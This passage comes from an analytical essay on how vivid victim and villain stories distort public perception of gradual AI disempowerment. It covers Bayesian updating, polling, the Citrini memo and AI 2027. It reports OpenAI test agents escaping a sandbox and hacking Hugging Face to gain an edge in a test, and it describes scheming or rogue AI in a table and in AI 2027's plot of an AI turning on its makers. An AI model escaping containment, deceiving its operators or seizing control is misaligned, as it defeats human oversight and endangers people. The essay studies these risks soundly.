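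This research bears directly on the charity experiments because "episodic frames" and "identified victims" are two names for the same kind of evidence, a case study of one person or a small group (Krupnikov and Levine, 2016). Focusing on Edith is supposed to make readers care about her, but it might also make them wonder why she didn't keep a copy of the form.

The risk depends on the case. In a study of political messages and attitudes to older people, Springer and Harwood (2015) found that some episodic messages worked by leading people to hold individuals responsible, but messages about a person who fitted the stereotype didn't have the same effects. Making the victim blameless doesn't completely solve the problem. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experimental results on people thinking worse of an innocent victim because of her suffering,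 and concluded that this happens more when the suffering has a stronger emotional impact. A harrowing eviction scene could therefore turn some readers against Edith.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend keeping a believable connection between the personal story and the policy. In Edith's story, that means explaining why the official couldn't overrule the software. The council had stopped training people to do it because so few decisions seemed to need changing. One line about the training is too little if the eviction gets three pages.

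### Why one person can't lose what everyone loses

Slow erosion creates a further difficulty that hunger and cyberattacks don't. For a story to have a victim, somebody must be injured at a particular time, by a cause that readers can trace. Losing a job fits well because the redundancy letter has a date, a signature and usually a reason. People who lose influence over the council get no such letter. A writer looking for a victim will therefore be drawn to unemployment, even if the forecast is mainly about influence.

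People can lose their jobs without their government becoming less responsive to voters, and the reverse is also true. In the plain council story, nobody is laid off, since the officials who know the old procedures retire.

The remedies differ too. A reader who has followed an unemployed bookkeeper for ten pages will probably want her to get retraining or a guaranteed income. Gradual disempowerment would continue even if she got both, and a guaranteed income would still leave her dependent on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

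Lost influence is difficult to write about directly because no individual had much of it to begin with. One vote almost never decides a council election. Residents had influence together, because enough votes, complaints and petitions could change what the council did. If that possibility disappears, each person's life may look almost the same as before.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from one life is. Suppose that one in four local campaigns succeeds while a council still responds to residents, and that none succeeds once it has stopped responding. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the council has stopped then watches a campaign fail. A failure was certain if the council had stopped responding, but 75% likely even if it hadn't, so by Bayes' rule the estimate should rise to

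(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.13.

The estimate should barely change. If the campaigns are independent, it should be about 66% after ten failures in a row. The harm becomes visible only across many campaigns, and a story about one person will usually include one or two.

### A typical victim and an extreme one

Edith's experience can be dated, and it is also extreme. Suppose the country has 400,000 claimants. Officials used to stop 2,000 people's payments by mistake each year. The software mistakenly stops 400 a year, and 20 of those people lose their homes. These numbers are invented, but in the plain story the software does make fewer mistakes than officials did. In any year, an eviction like Edith's happens to one claimant in 20,000.

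A reader who thinks Edith is typical will believe the software has made the benefits office worse at its job, but the writer believes it has made the office much better, which is why councils keep buying it. That reader might campaign for more accurate software, which suppliers would be happy to provide and which would give councils one more reason to stop training staff.

None of the experiments described here measured how often readers mistake an extreme case for a typical one. Giving the figures beside Edith's story should help to correct this mistake. The Rokia experiments suggest that it would also remove most of the extra sympathy her story creates, but if the later studies are right, the story creates very little.

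The writer could instead follow someone whose experience is ordinary:

> Tom Reyes gets every payment on time. In 2031 he and nine hundred neighbours petition the council to keep the evening bus, and within a minute each of them receives a courteous explanation of why the route must close. They elect a councillor who has promised to save it. She runs the software again, and it produces the same timetable. Tom buys a second-hand car and doesn't vote in the next election.

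Tom represents the forecast better than Edith does, because what happens to him happens to nearly everyone in the country. He has kept his income and home, so no reader will think the danger is destitution. But he is much less moving, and his story is ambiguous, since councils run entirely by people close bus routes too. It needs an accompanying thematic sentence, perhaps that residents won about a quarter of such campaigns in the 2020s and have won none since 2030.

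The story can keep Edith if it focuses less on the software's mistake and more on the failure to correct it. Ten years earlier, an official might have made the same mistake with her neighbour's address, but the neighbour could have taken her tenancy agreement to the office and had a clerk restore the payment that afternoon.

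## What a dramatized story tells readers to watch for

Readers of Edith's story will probably watch for evictions in real life. Few stories list their warning signs, so readers infer them from the events that reveal the danger. Even a reader who starts with the writer's exact estimate of the risk can go wrong later by raising or lowering it in response to the wrong events.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main worry about AI was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. But he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This is only one man's remark, and the experiments on villains and victims measured readers'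 concern and attitudes, not what they would look for afterwards. The idea that stories teach warning signs is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### Two sets of signs

Three signs are especially useful for spotting slow erosion. The first is labour's share of national income, which should fall if AI replaces workers. The second is how many decisions people delegate to AI systems without reviewing them. The third is how much officials depend on citizens. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit says states need people because people pay taxes and fight in the army.

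The dramatized council stories point to other signs, such as a rogue act by an AI system, a crash or a confession. The table compares these signs with what a reader would see if the plain forecast came true.

| Version | Sign that readers learn | What they would see if the plain forecast came true |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming AI | Software deceives or disobeys its operators | Software that does what councils ask |
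| Payments crisis | A sudden failure that nobody can repair | In most cases, no such failure and fewer mistakes each year |
| Reckless executive | A leak, a whistle-blower or a confession | Ordinary contracts and sales targets |
| Plain | Fewer overruled decisions and fewer staff who can do the work | Both, over fifteen years |

The dramatic signs are hard to miss, and they are the right signs for someone worried about Part II of Christiano's account, in which AI systems seek influence for its own sake. The slow signs are more ambiguous. If officials overrule the software less often, they may have given up, or the software may have improved. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful AI assistance from a harmful loss of human influence as an open research question.

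*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a partial answer. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it, so neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover qualifies. The council therefore needs to count how many officials could still run the benefits office by hand, as well as how many decisions officials overrule. An overrule rate of 1% is much more worrying if nobody can pay everyone manually than if forty officials still can, because with those forty the council could take back the work it has delegated.

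### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose more measures than the few mentioned earlier. The economic measures include how much AI systems spend without supervision and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. The cultural measures include the share of popular content that people still create, and how common and deep relationships between humans and AI systems become. The political measures include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services, and whether voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They concede that many of these societal systems have no outside reference point to measure them against.

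Labour's share of income is the easiest of these signs to find, and it shows that a slow sign can be noisy. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that one official American series has fallen by about 19% since its peak in 1960. It attributes the fall first to globalisation and automation, and later to the growth of a few dominant "superstar" firms. Most of the fall happened before modern AI existed. Kulveit and colleagues use a different series, which they describe as stable. A reader who wants to use this sign therefore has to choose a series and then separate any effect of AI from a decline that was already under way.

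In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the AI system, or act against their own values. In some, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, apparently sent them, and came back for the next instruction.

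The most common severe risk, distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different users may have started to leave feedback.

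This study, whose lead authors work at Anthropic, measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent, structural and pervasive. They also note that losing a skill isn't always a loss of power, since someone with GPS can manage without navigating by the stars. Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general, so user complaints may not reveal the problem.

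Much work seems to remain on the other measures on the list. Indicators of how much work people are ceding to AI are a "first step", according to CBS News. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking these losses over time, but says researchers first need to define more clearly what they are tracking.

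### What it means when nothing happens

A wrong warning sign does most of its damage when it fails to appear. The writer's invented estimates were 20% for slow erosion and 30% for a public crisis if erosion happens. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a crisis also has a 5% chance of happening without erosion, since benefits systems sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. If the whole fifteen years pass without one, Bayes' rule gives the writer a new estimate of

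(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

The writer's estimate falls only slightly, from 20% to 16%, because most erosion would have been quiet anyway.

Now take a reader who has learned from the dramatized version to expect a crisis in 80% of cases of erosion, and who agrees with the writer about everything else. After the same fifteen quiet years, this reader's estimate is

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.05.

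The reader reasoned correctly and started with the right probability. The story changed only how likely the reader thought a crisis would be if erosion happened, which made the reader's final estimate less than a third of the writer's.

The same reader will also overreact if a crisis does come. The writer's estimate would then rise to 60%, and the reader's to 80%.

The false reassurance builds up gradually. If half of the possible crises would have happened by the middle of the period and none has, the reader's estimate has fallen to about 13% by then, while the writer's is still 18%. Each quiet year makes the reader feel safer, but in a council that is losing control, a few more of the people who know the old procedures also retire each year.

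The gap widens further if the writer is watching a better sign. Suppose that overruled decisions would fall below 1% in 90% of cases with erosion and in 30% of cases without it, because good software also needs less correction. Suppose too that this sign and the crisis are independent once we know whether erosion is happening. If overruled decisions do fall below 1% and there is no crisis, the writer's estimate should rise to

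(0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.36.

The writer is now more worried than at the start, while a reader who looks only for a crisis is at 5%. Telling that reader about the overruled decisions would help, but only up to about 14%, because the missing crisis would still count for too much. So a writer can't fully correct a misleading scene by adding an accurate statistic beside it. The reader also needs to know that erosion would usually happen without the crisis. (None of this applies to a writer who really does expect a crisis 80% of the time.)

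### Getting used to it

Even readers who know which gradual change to watch for may fail to notice it. The best evidence for this comes from research on the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about the weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for that week in the 1980s.

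People tweeted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded with repetition. When a county had been unusually cold in the same season for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer produced extra tweets. The effect faded even faster for unusual heat, although that estimate was less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

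People had stopped finding the weather remarkable, but it still made them unhappy. To check whether they had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States becomes much hotter over this century than it was from 1981 to 2010. But the average year is only slightly warm compared with what people would by then consider normal, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected.

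Tweets about the weather show what people find worth mentioning, not what they know or believe about the climate. The study also covers only Twitter users, over less than three years. But the mechanism is easy to imagine in a council. If the share of decisions in which officials overrule the software falls by half a percentage point a year, from 9% to 1.5%, it falls 7.5 points over 15 years. An official who compares each year with five years earlier never sees a fall of more than 2.5 points. Someone who joined in the tenth year has never worked in an office where overruling the software was common.

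The council case may be worse in one respect, because measures of satisfaction might improve throughout. Unpleasant weather kept bothering people after they stopped talking about it, so a researcher could still detect the harm by measuring their mood. The council's residents get quicker and more accurate service, and the thumbs-up ratings in the Claude study suggest that people can be pleased with interactions that should worry them.

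### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they were after secret information that would help them in the test. Anthropic and Meta then reported breaches of their own. The OpenAI incident was a real example of the rogue acts that readers of takeover stories had learned to expect, so it offers a rough test of how such an event affects attention to slower risks.

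According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in late July calling for a way to slow AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, and within a week his posts had more than 170 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then cited the Hugging Face breach as a major reason to slow down.

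Loss of control over powerful AI systems was the risk that gained attention. The Straits Times described three ways AI could harm humans: people misuse it, it does damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it, or it develops goals that conflict with theirs. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* sorted doomsday scenarios into two categories: a superintelligence that controls people, and AI in the hands of hostile states or criminals. Neither article included people slowly losing influence through ordinary use of AI. Two articles are a small sample, but Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, also told CBS News that many people were talking about rogue AI, while the idea that AI could take over just by doing what it is supposed to do was "not in the mainstream consciousness".

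It is harder to tell what the public learned. Polls taken after the breach show widespread worry, but most can't show what the breach changed. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could be due to chance.

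Fear of extinction has grown over a longer period, at least among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. YouGov (2025) had already found this concern increasing among Americans during 2025, so the breach can't fully explain the rise.

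Comparing different polls doesn't help much, and the three below shouldn't be read as a trend, because the answers depend so heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll from a few weeks before the breach in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In October, 33% of adults told ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of it (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Politico got 63% by including everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could wipe out human society (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

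On the October poll question closest to slow erosion, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. People worry about undramatic dangers too. They may find the slow danger easy to believe in once a pollster names it, even if few would bring it up themselves.

But the 62% can't show an increase, because there is no earlier figure from the same question to compare it with. The worry also existed before the breach. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, from the spring of 2026, describes the decline of human skills and critical thinking as a recurring theme in people's answers. The question also covers only part of slow erosion, because it is about individuals who can't decide things for themselves, while Tom Reyes makes his own decisions well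 but the council ignores them.

Worry about jobs, another part of the slow story, did rise, but too early for the breach to have caused it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports a rise from 64% to 71% on a similar question over the two years to June 2026. People seem to have become more worried without any single event prompting it.

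There is good evidence that the breach drew attention to rogue AI, but no clear evidence that it increased concern about slow erosion. The polls can't show whether that concern changed, because none of these pollsters asked the same question about lost influence before and after July. The breach's effect is also hard to separate from that of the resignations, Amodei's essay, a dispute over data centres and an election campaign, which all came within a few months. And a real break-in may affect people differently from a fictional one.

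The breach is very weak evidence about whether slow erosion is happening. Test agents could break out of a badly secured environment whether or not councils were forgetting how to pay benefits. If the breach is equally likely either way, then by Bayes' rule the writer's estimate should stay at 20%.

### Whether an alarm helps slower risks

A defender of dramatic stories can reply that people who start to think about AI because of a break-in may go on to read about jobs, elections and councils. Moore and colleagues, whose own results are about slow change escaping notice, cite earlier research showing that policy tends to advance during "windows of opportunity", when the public is paying attention. On this view, an advocate for slow risks should welcome almost any alarm and have proposals ready when it comes.

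Some of what happened in 2026 fits this reply. CBS News published its long feature on gradual disempowerment, though the headline called it a scenario "you've never heard of". In the AP-NORC poll that Boston 25 News reported, about eight in ten Americans said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. A general slowdown would give councils more time to keep their trained staff, regardless of which fear led people to support it.

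The Straits Times notes that some critics have the opposite worry, that extreme fears distract people from nearer problems such as bias, misinformation and harm to mental health. Such fears could also distract people from slow erosion, but the article cites no measurements, and high concern about both hacking (73%) and lost decision-making in the October poll suggests that people can worry about several things at once. In Jain's poll, though, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 27% thought it likely to end humanity.

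It may be better to judge the reply by the measures an alarm leads to. After the summer's incidents, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be able to turn their systems off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill is a sensible response to a rogue agent, but it would not help the council. Its officials could have switched the software off at any time in fifteen years, but they never would because payments would have stopped by the next morning.

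Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a broader proposal to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets safety limits and to permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence. This might also slow erosion, although software that doesn't surpass human intelligence can still process a change of address more cheaply than a clerk.

Pollsters could find out whether the next alarm helps by asking people the same question before and after it. The question would be how likely they think it is that AI systems will run so much of their government that elections stop affecting what it does.

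## Two published scenarios: the Citrini memo and AI 2027

Writers have used these devices on a large audience in two well-known scenarios. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) presents accumulating job losses as a financial crisis, and it spread widely online within days. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a fast takeover rather than slow erosion, but its authors publicly explained why they kept a year in the title that was earlier than their own median estimates.

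### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published the memo on 22 February 2026. The firm wrote it from an idea by the investor Alap Shah. The memo imitates a quarterly report to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back over two bad years.

In the story, AI agents become good enough for companies to lay off many office workers. Profits rise, and companies spend part of the savings on more AI, which makes further layoffs possible. The laid-off workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them cut costs in the same way. Weak demand would normally discourage investment, but here spending on AI replaces spending on employees. One company in the memo used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total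 costs have fallen.

The damage then spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans from private funds, and life insurers hold much of that debt. By June 2028 investors are asking whether even people with excellent credit can keep paying their mortgages.

This is close to the economic part of gradual disempowerment, but the memo is mostly about lost income rather than lost influence, and it reaches a crisis in just over two years.

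Much of the drama comes from exact figures. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times contain many more. The decimal point makes 10.2% look calculated, but Citrini Research gives no calculation that leads to it instead of 8% or 13%. Each figure also makes the exact story less likely, by the conjunction rule.

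The memo also names dozens of real companies, mostly as casualties. ServiceNow, for example, charges by the number of people who use its software. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences, and ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and buying more AI. A decent, competent executive at ServiceNow might well do the same. Citrini Research writes, "Every side has their own villain, but the real villain is time," and the memo has no villain like Victor Crane.

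The only individual victim is an unnamed product manager at Salesforce, described in five sentences. She earned $180,000 a year, lost her job, searched for six months and now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. The writers immediately add that the arithmetic matters more than her story, and ask readers to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand workers. This avoids the problem with Edith Marlow, whose eviction was far from typical, but it also means that readers learn little about the product manager.

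One of the memo's two main turning points is Mastercard's results of April 2027, which Citrini Research calls "the point of no return" because AI shopping agents have started to avoid card fees. But nothing in the process the memo describes becomes irreversible then, since companies would keep replacing staff however people paid for their shopping.

The other turning point is a market crash in November 2027. Without it, shares might not be down by 38%, but unemployment would still be climbing, because the economy is already in recession by the second quarter of that year. The crash mostly reveals the damage, and the memo says it "only served to accelerate" what was happening. A reader could still learn to watch the stock market as a warning sign, even though in this story it keeps rising for months after the layoffs begin.

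### "A scenario, not a prediction"

The Citrini memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses. The memo ends by reminding them that it is still February 2026 and that some of the events certainly won't happen. But it gives no probability for the crisis, so a reader who finishes it thinking the crisis is 40% likely can't tell whether the writers agree.

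Some journalists dropped the distinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called the story hypothetical, but also wrote that "Citrini forecasts" layoffs and that it "predicted" the end of travel-booking platforms. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) has a headline in which the S&P 500 is simply "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". These writers had read the label, or at least had it in front of them. (The next section covers experiments on whether disclaimers work.)

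The firm's later advice fits the label. In June 2026, Citrini told subscribers in *Macro Memo* (2026) that it was still "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and American shares. This is weak evidence of what the writers believed in February, because shares also keep rising in their story until October 2026.

### The Monday after

The memo had more than 22 million views on X, according to Kikar's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026), an Israeli news report. A view only means that a post appeared on somebody's screen, so far fewer people will have read the memo itself, which is several thousand words long. But its readers included the investor Michael Burry, who shared it, and a senior White House economist, who dismissed it as science fiction.

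On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%. Reporters disagreed about how much the memo contributed. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, wrote that it "directly contributed" to the fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Choe (2026), in the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, did not mention the memo and attributed the losses to President Trump's decision to raise a new tariff from 10% to 15%, and to investors' existing fears about companies that AI might undercut.

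The economist Paul Krugman thought the memo "may have played a role". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners despite occasional notices that it was a play. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over Welles's broadcast, and journalists may be just as tempted to exaggerate the memo's effect on the market.

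Individual shares are better evidence than the index, because different companies had different news that day.

| Share | Fall on 23 February | What reporters connected it with |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | A new Anthropic tool for updating old IBM software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool for finding security flaws |
| American Express | 7.2% | Research on AI job losses |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The Citrini memo |

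The figure for American Express comes from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), and DoorDash's comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). Both appear in the memo as casualties. The Edge Singapore reported that delivery and payment shares fell as Citrini Research described the risks to them. Since these companies fell several times as much as the index, the memo probably contributed to their losses.

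The fall in the market as a whole is much harder to attribute to the memo. Digital Today mentions a warning about AI shares from the writer Nassim Taleb at around the same time, and nobody can separate the effects of the memo, Taleb's warning, the tariffs and Anthropic's announcements. Falling prices also don't show that investors believed the memo's story, since a trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell DoorDash shares because they expect others to sell.

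According to Kikar, Shah told Bloomberg Television that the market's reaction was bigger than expected. He repeated that they had written a scenario, not a forecast, and suggested considering a tax on AI companies' exceptional profits to help workers who lose out.

### The rebuttal from Citadel Securities

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). The paper began by copying the memo's style with real figures. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Flight then mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical story on Substack.

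The memo's writers had claimed no such certainty, so Flight, like the headline writers, treated a scenario as a forecast. That reading is understandable, because the memo is written in the past tense and gives figures to one decimal place. His job figures are also weak evidence against the memo, which puts most of the layoffs after February 2026.

His economic arguments, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarised for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, are stronger. New technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers on this scale would also need far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. That would slow the loop, which the memo describes as having no brake.

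Flight also argues that if AI makes goods cheaper, people can afford more of them. He says total demand would collapse only if labour income collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing. The memo's scenario doesn't require conditions that extreme. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar on consumption and owners spend 40. Moving $100 billion from wages to profits would then cut consumer spending by $50 billion, even though owners were still spending. Whether that causes a recession depends on what happens to the rest of the money, since investing it in data centres, for example, would also create demand and some jobs.

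The outcome also depends on how governments respond. In the simulations in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, rapid adoption of AI can cut demand enough to cause a crisis, but fast and large redistribution can fully offset the loss. The economist Claudia Sahm made a similar objection to the memo, saying that such a crisis would bring large-scale government intervention. So the disagreement over the memo is partly about technology and partly about whether Congress would send people money in time.

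The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested a less dramatic possibility to the Financial Times: AI could cause another Engels' pause, the economists' term for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. In that case, there might be no crash or other sudden change. The memo would have been wrong about 2028, but workers would still be getting a smaller share of economic output.

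### What the Kalshi price measures

Kalshi, a company that runs markets where people bet on future events, soon offered a contract called "Will the Citrini scenario happen?" It pays out if official releases before July 2028 meet at least three of these five conditions:

- Unemployment rises above 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract was issued.
- Home values fall more than 10% in a year in at least one of six large cities.
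- Labour's share of gross domestic income falls below 50%.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

Traders first priced the contract at about 10 cents on the dollar, implying about a one in ten chance. The price later rose above 30 cents, which Kalshi reported as the likelihood of a real-life Citrini scenario. The latest available prices are from mid-June 2026. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) lists a last trade at 29 cents, with only about $876 traded in a day, and Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* shows 31%.

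Even if 31% is the right price for this contract, it isn't the probability of the memo's story, because none of the five conditions is about AI. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of them. The S&P 500 lost more than half its value, home values in Phoenix fell by far more than 10% in a year, and consumer prices in 2009 were lower than a year before. Unemployment peaked at 10.0%, just short of the threshold. A war, a banking failure or a pandemic could also meet three of the conditions before July 2028.

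The contract could even pay out because AI disappoints. In a Deloitte downside scenario for the American economy, AI investments earn far less than investors expect. In the memo, AI works better than expected, but a bad enough version of either scenario could meet the contract's conditions.

The price therefore covers two kinds of outcome:

P(contract pays) = P(it pays and AI displacement is the cause) + P(it pays for another reason).

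If traders expected AI displacement to cause 40% of such crises (a hypothetical figure), a price of 31% would imply about a 12% chance of a crisis like the one in the memo. The chance of the exact story, in which Zendesk defaults in September 2027, would be far lower.

The contract can also fail to pay even if events closely follow the scenario it is named after. In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then falls by 38%, to about 4,960. That is only around 27% below its close on 23 February 2026, two days before the contract opened, so the fall probably wouldn't meet the 30% condition. The memo's outcomes for unemployment, home values and labour's share of income would still meet three conditions. But the memo reports the 10.2% unemployment figure on 30 June 2028, the last day that counts, so the contract might not pay if the same events happened a few months later.

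*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* offers better tests of whether AI is the cause. An ordinary recession could push unemployment above 10% without especially hurting the wages of people whose work AI can do. The paper's version of the crisis would look much less likely if, by 2028, wages in the occupations most exposed to AI had kept up with the average and new kinds of work that complement AI were appearing as fast as in earlier waves of automation. It would also count against the crisis if falling prices had more than made up for lower wages and loan defaults hadn't risen in exposed industries.

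### The year in the title

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Their story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research during 2027, until one called Agent-4 starts to work against its makers. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one of the two endings, it votes to continue, and AI systems kill almost everyone.

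AI 2027 has a named antagonist and a turning point. Both are part of the forecast, unlike Halden in the council story, because the authors thought a fast takeover by misaligned AI was a serious possibility. The dispute has been about which year it might happen.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of very powerful AI was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by publication. The authors kept 2027 because they still considered it the most likely single year, and the project's website now has a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

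The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. They differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as in this invented example.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
| 2028 | 18% | 52% |
| 2029 | 12% | 64% |
| 2030 | 8% | 72% |
| Later or never | 28% | – |

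The mode here is 2027 and the median is 2028. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 66% chance that powerful AI won't arrive by the end of it. Few people who see "2027" in a title will guess that the writers think it will probably arrive later.

Critics objected that the warning would go out of date too soon. If 2028 begins and OpenBrain's real counterparts haven't lost control of their AI systems, people may decide that the authors were wrong about the danger as well as the date. But by the table's figures, they should be more worried about 2028 if 2027 passes without an arrival, because the chance of arrival in 2028 then rises from 18% to 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

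Lifland has conceded that the team could have communicated its uncertainty better. The defence of the title is that a more accurate one, giving the date as probably around 2028 but possibly much later, would have attracted less attention. AI 2027 did attract plenty, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. But nobody knows how many readers the year in the title brought in, because no version was published without it.

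The defence can be tested with a rough calculation. Suppose the year in the title doubled the readership and had a 66% chance of passing uneventfully. The dated title would still keep more readers on average than an undated one, unless more than about three-quarters of readers stopped listening after an uneventful year. On these invented numbers, the title looks like a good bet for its authors.

Readers who feel misled by the date in AI 2027's title may also discount warnings from people who never gave a date, including those who write about slow erosion. Those writers would lose credibility because of a title that gained them no readers.

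### The authors' own grades

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The group was assessing its own work, but its estimate suggests that the date in the title is too early.

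At that pace, events would take about one and a half times as long as in the story. In the story, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. Dividing 23 by 0.65 gives 35 months, which puts that milestone in about March 2028. This assumes a constant pace, but the authors expect AI to speed up its own development, and it isn't possible to tell from the early months whether it will.

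The grades also cover only the least dramatic part of the scenario. Predictions about benchmark scores and spending in 2025 can come true even if no AI system ever turns against its developers. Accurate early predictions are some evidence that the authors understand the technology, but much weaker evidence for the ending.

Even so, this is more than the Citrini memo offered in February. AI 2027 came with published estimates of when things would happen, which other people can check, and a reader who visited the website could learn that 2027 was the mode.

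### Does a missed date destroy trust?

The year 2027 hasn't begun, so nobody can yet measure the harm a wrong forecast would do. The closest evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected. This suggests that people stop responding after too many false alarms, and that the consequences can be serious.

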